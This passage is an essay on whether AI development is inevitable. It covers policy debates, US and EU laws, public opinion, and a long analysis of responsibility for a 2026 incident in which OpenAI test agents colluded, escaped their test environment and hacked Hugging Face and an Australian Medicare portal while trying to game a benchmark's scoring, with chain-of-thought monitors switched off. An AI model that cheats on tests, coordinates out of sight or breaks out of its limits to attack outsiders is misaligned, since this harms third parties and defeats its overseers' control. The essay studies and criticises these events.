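In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for similar beliefs outside Congress by comparing one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments halt its development. The investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to accelerate and regards regulators as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on the harm that AI already does to marginalised people.

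Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic. Each presents the future as more or less settled unless people adopt its author's remedy. MIRI's remedy is a global off-switch, Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is community-led research. Policymakers who accept any one of these stories will consider fewer options. Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to test rules on a small scale, record how AI systems actually affect people, and revise the rules as they learn.

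But someone who warns that AI will kill everyone unless governments halt it is claiming that governments can halt it. DAIR explicitly defends refusing to build harmful systems. These are predictions about what will happen if people do nothing, and they allow that action could change the outcome. Oldenburg and Papyshev have shown that the texts are narrow, but they acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, so they haven't shown that the texts limited anyone's choices.

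They are more persuasive about the assumption that a model's size measures its danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on this assumption when it used a threshold of $10^{26}$ computing operations in training to decide which models needed special attention. California and New York later put the same number in their laws. But a smaller model can do serious harm if somebody uses it in the wrong place.

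### Can the belief make itself true?

The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen wrote that even if technology does not drive history, it matters that influential people believe it does. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2026) opens with their remark.

A simple calculation shows how a belief in inevitability could fulfil itself. Suppose that campaigning for a law costs a legislator 2 units of effort and goodwill, and that the law would be worth 10 units to her if it passed. If *p* is the chance that a serious campaign succeeds, she should campaign when

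$$10p>2,\quad\text{or}\quad p>20\%.$$

Suppose the true chance is 50%, but witnesses have convinced every legislator that it is 10%. Given that belief, it is sensible for each legislator not to campaign. Nobody does, the law fails, and the witnesses seem to have been right.

A belief in inevitability can fulfil itself only where the outcome depends on the people who hold it. A senator's opinion can decide whether a bill gets a hearing, but it cannot make a training method more efficient or put chips in a Chinese data centre. So the complaint that governments are too slow is the most likely to fulfil itself, and the claim that discovery follows a fixed path is the least likely.

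The belief can also make people build faster. The IEEE magazine's essay describes a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard mostly wrote and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. It warned that a nuclear chain reaction was almost certainly close and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The warning helped to start the American bomb project, which raced to build a weapon although it had no serious competitor.

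Governments that consider AI inevitable have also spent money to speed its development. The New Atlantis notes that the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes in May 2023, the month of the first Senate hearing. Britain was offering tax breaks to AI companies. This money is small compared with private investment, and AI would surely have advanced without it. Still, a government that funds a technology cannot reasonably describe it as an outside force.

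The same IEEE essay criticises Senator Bernie Sanders's account of AI as deterministic because it leaves people to adapt. In a video of October 2025, he presented AI as something that is happening to Americans, who must protect themselves with measures such as a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. But describing AI this way did not stop Sanders from trying to obstruct it two months later, when he called for a national moratorium on new data centres.

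### Learning to like what is coming

People might also stop resisting a technology because they persuade themselves that it isn't so bad, which psychologists call rationalisation. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In the opposite case, known as the sweet lemon, people find merits in something unpleasant that they expect to get.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested both reactions. In the week before the 2000 presidential election, they approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts, supposedly from experts with an excellent record, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. They then rated from 1 to 9 how desirable each man's presidency would be.

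Republicans gave either candidate, Bush or Gore, a higher rating when they had read that he was likely to win. Democrats did the same, although the increase in their ratings of Bush was modest and could have been chance (*p* = 0.07). People who supported neither party showed no such pattern, which suggests that people rationalise only outcomes they care about.

The second experiment tested this directly. The researchers told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was a very large rise or cut for some students and a small one for others. Students disliked a large rise less when it seemed more likely, and they valued a large cut less when it seemed less likely. The odds did not affect how they felt about small changes.

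The question had twelve versions, and each went to only about 17 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Expecting a rise made the students less opposed to it, but they still preferred cuts, however likely a rise was.

Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, then studied what happens when an expected change becomes real. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies. In the first, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 San Franciscans the day before a ban on plastic water bottles took effect and 50 others the following week. The second group liked the ban more.

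Laurin's second study concerned smokers in Ontario, which was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. They first estimated how much of their smoking they did in such places. Laurin asked 127 of them again two days before the ban, and another 121 two days after it. Only the second group changed their answers, remembering that they had smoked less there than they first said. They had apparently decided that the law took little away from them.

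In the third study, 621 Americans gave their opinion of Donald Trump twice before his inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many had become more positive as had become more negative. The shift also appeared among people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin infers that polls about a proposed policy will overestimate how much opposition remains once it takes effect.

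None of these experiments was about AI, but they suggest that telling people AI is inevitable would make them somewhat less hostile to it. However, two of the three changes Laurin studied were bans. If people get used to whatever becomes real, they should get used to a limit on AI as readily as to AI itself, which gives an advantage to whoever acts first. A legislator who fears a backlash against such a limit may therefore be overestimating it.

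### What the public wants

American opinion hasn't followed the sweet-lemon pattern so far. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. AI came to seem much more inevitable over those years. Rationalisation may have slowed the rise in concern, but it did not prevent it.

In a survey published in October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the pollsters' own summary, adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

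Very few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, who wanted slower development but also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States can do both only if China slows down too, or if its own lead is large enough that it can slow down and stay ahead. The public seems to want a result that one government cannot guarantee, though it could try to negotiate it.

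These surveys asked more about what people want than about what they think is possible. Pew came closer to asking about the latter in April 2025, when 59% of Americans said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their own lives, and 55% said they would like more. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he expected self-driving trucks to take his job and that he could do nothing to control it. "It's going to evolve," he said. One driver can't stop self-driving trucks, but he can vote for the legislators who decide whether a truck may use the road without a driver.

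### From SB 1047 to the laws in force

California nearly enacted the kind of law the public says it wants. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate AI models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

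Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September without claiming that regulation was futile. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of where people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 but puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it singles out the largest models and companies even more than SB 1047 did. It also demands less of developers, dropping the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives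 are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

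The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. For the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, companies must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and can order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

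| Measure | Status | Main duties for developers of the largest models | Can officials block a model under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit | Yes, through the courts |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, report on each model, incident reports | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No |
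| AI Act, European Union | Enforceable for these models since August 2026 | Risk tests, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Yes |

Another part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These systems will need risk controls, records and human oversight. The requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, as The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those for AI built into regulated products were postponed to August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready.

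The postponement supports the complaint that governments are slow, but the EU left the duties for general-purpose models in place, so the delay does not show that governments can do nothing.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Senate removed this provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to attach a similar measure to that year's defence bill, but failed.

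President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose rules the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a federal law that would override many of them.

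This campaign is evidence against the idea that laws make no difference to AI, because its supporters would have little reason to spend a year trying to abolish rules that had no effect. They can answer that fifty sets of rules would burden companies without making anyone safer. They may be right, but that is an objection to bad laws, and in making it they accept that laws can change what developers do.

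So far, the American state laws have mostly changed what developers must disclose, which is a weak form of steering. Employees, journalists and courts can hold a company to a safety framework it has published, and a company that has to describe a risk may decide to reduce it. But a developer that publishes an alarming report can still release the model the same day. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 did more to interrupt a release than either state law could.

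### Limits on data centres

Town councils and county boards often decide whether anyone may build a data centre for training AI models, though they have no authority over what the models may do. Residents who object mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and few are trying to prevent an AI takeover.

Their objections have had some effect. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, found that opponents blocked about $18 billion of American data-centre projects and delayed about $46 billion more between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 St. Charles, a city in Missouri, stopped accepting data-centre applications for a year. Madison, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause in January 2026.

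States have also considered pausing data-centre approvals. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to stop them for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, so that a council could study the effects on the grid and electricity prices. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. Her objection was about local jobs and, like Newsom's veto, did not concern whether a state is able to limit the technology.

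Texas took a milder approach in 2025 with a law known as SB 6. New electricity users, including data centres, that need 75 megawatts or more must help pay for their connection to the grid, and the grid operator can cut their power in an emergency before it cuts off homes. The law does not limit how many data centres companies can build.

How much such limits slow AI depends on whether the projects move elsewhere. Suppose local governments block a share *b* of the computing capacity that companies would otherwise have, and a share *r* of this gets built somewhere else. If total capacity grows by a factor *G* each year, the delay is

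$$\frac{-\ln\left[1-b(1-r)\right]}{\ln G}\text{ years}.$$

If pauses block 20% of capacity, three-quarters of that moves elsewhere, and capacity doubles every year, companies reach any given total about 27 days late. If none of it moves, the delay is nearly four months. Scattered local pauses therefore mostly change where companies build. A pause across many states at once would delay them more, though they could still build abroad.

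Trump's executive order of December 2025 proposed that the federal law leave most state rules on data centres alone, so states could still regulate the buildings even if they lost much of their control over AI models.

### Too early, or aimed at the wrong firms

Critics of these laws have better arguments than the claim that AI's course is inevitable. One is that legislators are guessing which uses of AI will do harm. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that the EU decided in advance which uses are risky, though a "low-risk" system can do harm in a setting nobody considered. They want governments to put more effort into complaints procedures and compensation for harm that has already happened. They cite nuclear power, where American regulators revised their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

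This is good advice for hiring software, whose mistakes come to light one applicant at a time. It is riskier for a system whose first failure could do irreversible damage, which is what MIRI fears. Oldenburg and Papyshev raise this objection and reply that most AI failures so far have been gradual and visible, but they leave open whether that will continue.

The second complaint is about cost. Altman told the senators that a new law should not stop small companies and researchers from innovating. The concern is reasonable, because compliance costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's revenue. A $1 million safety report would take 0.2% of revenue at a firm that earns $500 million, but 20% at one that earns $5 million. California's revenue threshold largely solves this problem. Such a threshold also addresses the suspicion that big developers welcome regulation because it shuts out their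 competitors.

The New Atlantis makes the opposite complaint, that the EU's AI Act as first proposed put most of the responsibility on those who use AI. The proposal left out general-purpose models, partly because large technology companies had lobbied for this. A hospital, for example, would have had to answer for a system it had not built and could not inspect. Legislators later added duties for developers. They have now postponed mainly the duties for high-risk uses, so for the moment the burden falls more on developers than the original proposal intended.

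Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended to the Senate that Congress regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. This makes sense for a tool with one purpose but is less convincing for a general model, because only the developer can test it before millions of people use it in ways that no regulator has listed.

### The White House accord

According to the Los Angeles Times, President Trump's main reason for refusing to slow AI is that doing so would give China an advantage. Truman made the same argument about the Soviet Union in 1950. In the October survey, 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and slightly fewer than half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China. A science teacher in Utah told the pollsters' reporters that she did not see why "they're doing it" should settle the matter.

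On 29 September 2026 Trump nevertheless signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". He promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

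The accord includes outside auditors, which California gave up to get SB 53 signed. In 2024, several of the largest AI developers opposed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits. Two years later, they promised audits at the White House. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have reported on whether a company was obeying the law, and the state's attorney general could have acted against a company that wasn't. Under the accord, a company that ignores its auditor breaks a promise to the president, who has said he does not want to slow it down.

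## The Hugging Face attack: who answers for what AI agents do

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, about eleven weeks before the head of OpenAI signed the White House accord. An agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can work through a long task by itself. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company, and OpenAI did not realise what they had done until a week after the attack ended. People give several reasons for thinking that AI is out of control, and this case best supports the claim that AI systems act on their own. It is also hard to say who is to blame, because the people running the test did not choose the attack.

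### What happened, and who decided what

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its newest models could hack. In the test, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

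The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But they had also read a published paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scoring program would check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. The attack gained them nothing, because the scoring program would already have accepted their answers.

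The technical report and a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), show several points where staff could have stepped in.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another; some reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed both in late May |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
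| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, repaired it and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | Continued to work inside OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
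| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems | OpenAI followed up an alert, stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

Other important decisions came before any of these alarms. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators have said that some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and had sometimes rewarded it for cheating during training.

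For the test, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It also ran the test without monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the notes it writes as it works) and alert staff to anything dangerous, though it already used such monitors on many of its training runs. OpenAI later estimated that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is for the system in use by late August, after OpenAI had studied the incident, so the July version might have done worse.

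Outsiders have checked little of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, explains that they did not examine how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI handled the incident. Nearly everything the public knows about the human decisions therefore comes from OpenAI, which made them. Much of its account is unflattering, which makes it more believable, but nobody independent can say what it leaves out.

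### An email to a public inbox

On 19 June, Australian time, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. Somebody had asked it to research medical spending. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

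OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of old runs and had recorded it by 12 August. It told Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days later, by writing to an address for security tips from the public. The portal still had the flaw when government staff tested it the following week. Anyone else who found the flaw in the meantime could also have used it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to apologise in person on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because "we wanted to understand more of the facts" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

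Kwon's explanation describes an ordinary human decision. An AI agent broke into the portal, but people at OpenAI decided when to tell the Australians and whom to contact. They could act faster when they wanted to, since they told Hugging Face on the day they found the connection. Part of the later delay was the Australian government's fault. Its staff did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it only nine days after it arrived.

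### The argument that nobody is responsible

In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. He started from the traditional view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can act on them. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave and so answers for a faulty design, while an operator who ignores the instructions answers for misuse. But a machine that learns can change its own rules of behaviour. If neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do, neither controls it, and Matthias concluded that blaming either would be unjust.

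This partly fits the attack on Hugging Face, because no engineer wrote a rule telling the agents to break into another company, and there is no evidence that anyone predicted they would. But the case is simpler than the ones Matthias had in mind, because OpenAI was both the maker and the operator. OpenAI never released the main model, so no customer could have misused it, although a group of state attorneys general accused the company of having "released" it without adequate safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

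Matthias saw that society could avoid the gap by not using such machines, but he dismissed this in passing as "not a realistic option". He therefore treated their use as inevitable. But if a company can decline to run a machine it cannot predict, then running it is a choice, and the company can answer for that choice even if it cannot answer for each thing the machine does.

But a company consists of many people. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. The same problem appears in OpenAI's account of the weeks before the attack. One team saw the agents exchanging messages in late May, and on-call staff found the messages again on 27 June. Yet the leaders who dealt with the failure in early July did not understand that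 the agents were working together.

Thompson still thought that individuals could be held responsible. He objected to blaming only the person at the top, who may have been unable to prevent the harm, and to blaming the organisation as a whole, which can leave nobody answerable. He held that each official is responsible for their own contribution, and that ignorance excuses them only if they could not reasonably have been expected to know. If OpenAI's leaders did not know what their staff had seen, part of the question is who should have made sure such reports reached them.

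Each person's blame also doesn't shrink just because more people share it. If any one of five people could have stopped the test and none did, each of them made a difference. Thompson later proposed that organisations appoint someone in advance to look for ways they might fail. OpenAI has now done something similar on a small scale. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

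OpenAI published extracts from the agents' chains of thought, in which one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" before going ahead. Other agents called it unethical and refused to take part. The extracts suggest that the models could apply a rule against hacking outsiders, which makes the failure to enforce that rule more serious. But an agent cannot pay Hugging Face compensation or be deterred by a lawsuit, and blaming it would not tell OpenAI's staff what to do differently.

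### Conscience and the word "technology"

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who wrote one of the first chatbots, called the belief in technological inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". If a development will happen anyway, nobody has to feel responsible for it. He thought scientists and engineers were using this belief to avoid asking whether they should do their work at all. Oppenheimer had similarly said that people argue about a "technically sweet" invention only after they have made it work.

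Leo Marx, a historian at MIT, thought the problem was partly in the language. "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen," he wrote in an essay that Schneider's *Technology as "an all-purpose agent of change"* quotes at length. People began to use the word in its present broad sense only fairly recently. It lumps together machines, companies, skills and laws, and people speak of this mixture as though it acted by itself. Marx thought this relieves citizens of difficult decisions and also makes them feel powerless.

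OpenAI's technical report follows the habit that Marx described. In it, OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But OpenAI chose the test that contained the tasks, and it trained the models to be persistent. Only the messages came as a surprise, and some of its staff had known about those since May. The company does not use this description as an excuse, since it also lists its own failures in the report. There it wrote that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In the shorter account, published the same day, it wrote "should have", which is much closer to accepting blame.

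Marx's remark is less convincing about AI agents than about technology in general because these agents, unlike a hammer, picked their own target. An explanation that mentioned only people would leave out why the agents chose Hugging Face. Schneider goes further than Marx and suggests that talk of rogue AI distracts from the politics of the industry. This doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack well, because the agents did go rogue, and finding out why they were able to requires asking who set up the test.

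Schneider is more persuasive about what he calls innovation amnesia, the tendency to forget existing rules when something new comes along. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made much the same point when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), he said the people behind a new technology are not above the law and compared AI to cars and toys.

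### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people still blame him because he chose to drink before driving. Aristotle defended laws that doubled the penalty for drunk offenders, arguing that they could have stayed sober. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for the idea that a person answers for something they can no longer control if an earlier choice of theirs led to it.

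Tracing is the most direct reply to Matthias. On 12 July nobody at OpenAI could have stopped the attack without first learning of it. But people had ordinary control over the decision not to stop the test in June and the decision to restart it on 7 July without the monitors.

The philosopher Manuel Vargas objected in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often make the earlier choice too soon to foresee its result. In one of his stories, a teenager called Jeff notices that jerks are popular and deliberately turns himself into one. Years later he has to lay off some employees and does it cruelly, because that is what he is now like. Most people would blame him. But no 15-year-old could foresee those layoffs, so if his responsibility depends on the choice he made as a teenager, he seems not to be responsible. Vargas concluded that tracing explains much less about responsibility than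 philosophers had supposed.

John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Vargas describes the result in too much detail. They argue that although the boy could not foresee mistreating those particular employees, he could foresee that a jerk will treat people badly, which is enough to hold him responsible.

How precisely someone must foresee the harm matters a great deal for OpenAI. Its staff probably could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. But by 6 July they knew that agents in this test had taken control of an internal service, so they could foresee that agents might break out again. They could also foresee that an agent with hacking skills and internet access might harm an outsider.

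Vargas's objection is stronger for earlier decisions, when people had more control but could foresee less. When OpenAI began training the model to be persistent, it had complete control over its plans but much less idea of where they would lead. It had studied cheating by models for a decade and knew that they did it, but a model that finds an answer online does little damage. The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is the best candidate for blame because by then OpenAI had both control and foresight.

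The objection will also weaken with time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests. METR had documented dozens more incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A company whose agents escape from a test in 2027 will find it very hard to claim that nobody could have expected it.

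### Was it reckless?

Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, a person who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" is reckless if doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation. Someone who should have noticed the risk but did not is only negligent.

California's civil suit accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, and the state can win without proving recklessness. Some of its accusations still come close to alleging recklessness. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges "disregard for public safety" and "known testing of a dangerous product without oversight". Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that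 Bonta's office also says OpenAI "knew" its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed.

The risk was probably substantial by early July, since agents had already got past the limits of their tests at least twice.

Whether it was unjustifiable depends on what OpenAI gained by taking it. A company has to know how well its models can hack before it can decide how to release them safely, and it cannot find out with the filters on. That is a good reason to switch off the filters. It is not a good reason to do without the monitors, because an alarm that only reads an agent's notes and alerts staff does not make the agent any worse at the test. The American judge Learned Hand suggested a rule for such cases in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its cost *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

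$$B<PL.$$

Suppose monitoring the tests would have cost $200,000 and a break-in at another company would do $20 million of damage. Monitoring is worth its cost if the chance of a break-in is above 1%. These figures are invented, but 1% would have been a low estimate after a month in which agents had twice taken over or misused OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI now requires monitors on all such tests of its most capable models, so monitoring is evidently practical. American courts usually refuse to treat a later repair as proof of fault, because doing so might make companies afraid to make repairs, but people outside the courts can still infer fault from OpenAI's new requirement.

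Conscious disregard is much harder to show. The people who responded on 5 July took the damaged service offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked the flaw before the tests resumed. If they wrongly believed that these measures would be enough, they were at most careless. The decision of 27 June looks worse, because on-call staff knew that agents were using OpenAI's network in ways nobody had intended and still advised against stopping the test. But OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons, and they may have thought that the activity could not spread beyond the company.

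The law also has no settled answer on whose knowledge counts as a company's, which is another case of the problem of many hands. In 1987 an American appeals court held that a bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. If the same applies to OpenAI, it knew in early July that its agents were communicating, had reached the internet and had taken over a service. Other courts have refused to find a guilty mind by combining the partial knowledge of several people.

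OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That could help OpenAI argue that its conduct was not a gross departure from normal practice, but normal practice can be too low a standard. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owners of two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm because they carried no working radio to receive weather reports. Few tugboats had radios then, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new safety device. The comparison is rather unfavourable to OpenAI, which already had the monitors and used them elsewhere.

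No court has ruled on any of this yet. The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the company itself reported these cases and that nobody has confirmed them as cyberattacks. The state says that OpenAI refused to hand over detailed information, while OpenAI says that it has cooperated. On the published facts, a charge of negligence looks strong. Recklessness would require evidence that somebody who approved the restart on 7 July knew about the agents' earlier internet access, knew that nobody had switched on the monitors, and went ahead anyway.

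### "If we don't, someone else will"

People who work on dangerous technology often say refusing would make no difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did this work, but says somebody else will take the job if he turns it down.

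Glover took the excuse seriously because he thought the consequences of an act matter more than avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing. If refusing changes nothing, the consequences give the scientist no reason to refuse. But Glover thought people conclude this much too easily, because they treat a small difference as no difference and overlook the effect of their example on others.

Glover showed what is wrong with ignoring small differences by imagining a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Each bandit still takes 100 beans and the villagers are just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any one villager. Glover concluded that a share of a harm counts, however small.

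The same reasoning applies to a share of a probability. Suppose a project has an expected harm of *H*, and if one person refuses to do it, somebody else will with probability *p*. The replacement may be more or less careful, so let the harm be *s* times as large in that case. Refusing then reduces the expected harm by

$$H-psH=H(1-ps).$$

If a person who refuses to work on a project has a 90% chance of being replaced by someone equally careful, refusing prevents a tenth of the expected harm. For a project expected to kill 1,000 people, that is 100 lives. If the replacement would do only half as much harm, refusing prevents 55% of the expected harm.

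Refusing can reduce harm even when replacement is certain, because the replacement may take time to start. If the harm is 10 units a month and the replacement needs six months to start, refusing prevents 60 units.

The formula also shows when the excuse works. If replacement is 90% certain and the replacement would do 20% more harm, refusing makes things worse by 8% of *H*. This is the usual defence of a company that considers itself the careful one. At 90% certainty, the company only has to believe that its rivals are about 11% more dangerous than itself, and most companies could probably convince themselves of that.

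The 90% also depends on what other people decide. If ten people could take the scientist's job and each had a 21% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepted would be about 90%. The job would very likely be filled even though most candidates would refuse it. If his refusal and others like it halved each person's chance of accepting, the chance of the job being filled would fall to about 67%, and a third of the expected harm would depend on him instead of a tenth. Even fewer candidates exist for building a frontier model than for that job.

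The excuse may justify OpenAI's decision to build the models, but it does not justify testing them without monitors or waiting a month to write to Australia. The company is probably right that other developers will soon have models that can hack as well as the ones it tested in July, and somebody else might have trained something similar if OpenAI had not. But if OpenAI had monitored its tests and written to Australia sooner, no competitor would have run unmonitored tests or delayed the letter in its place.

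## Pauses by AI companies: can developers slow down?

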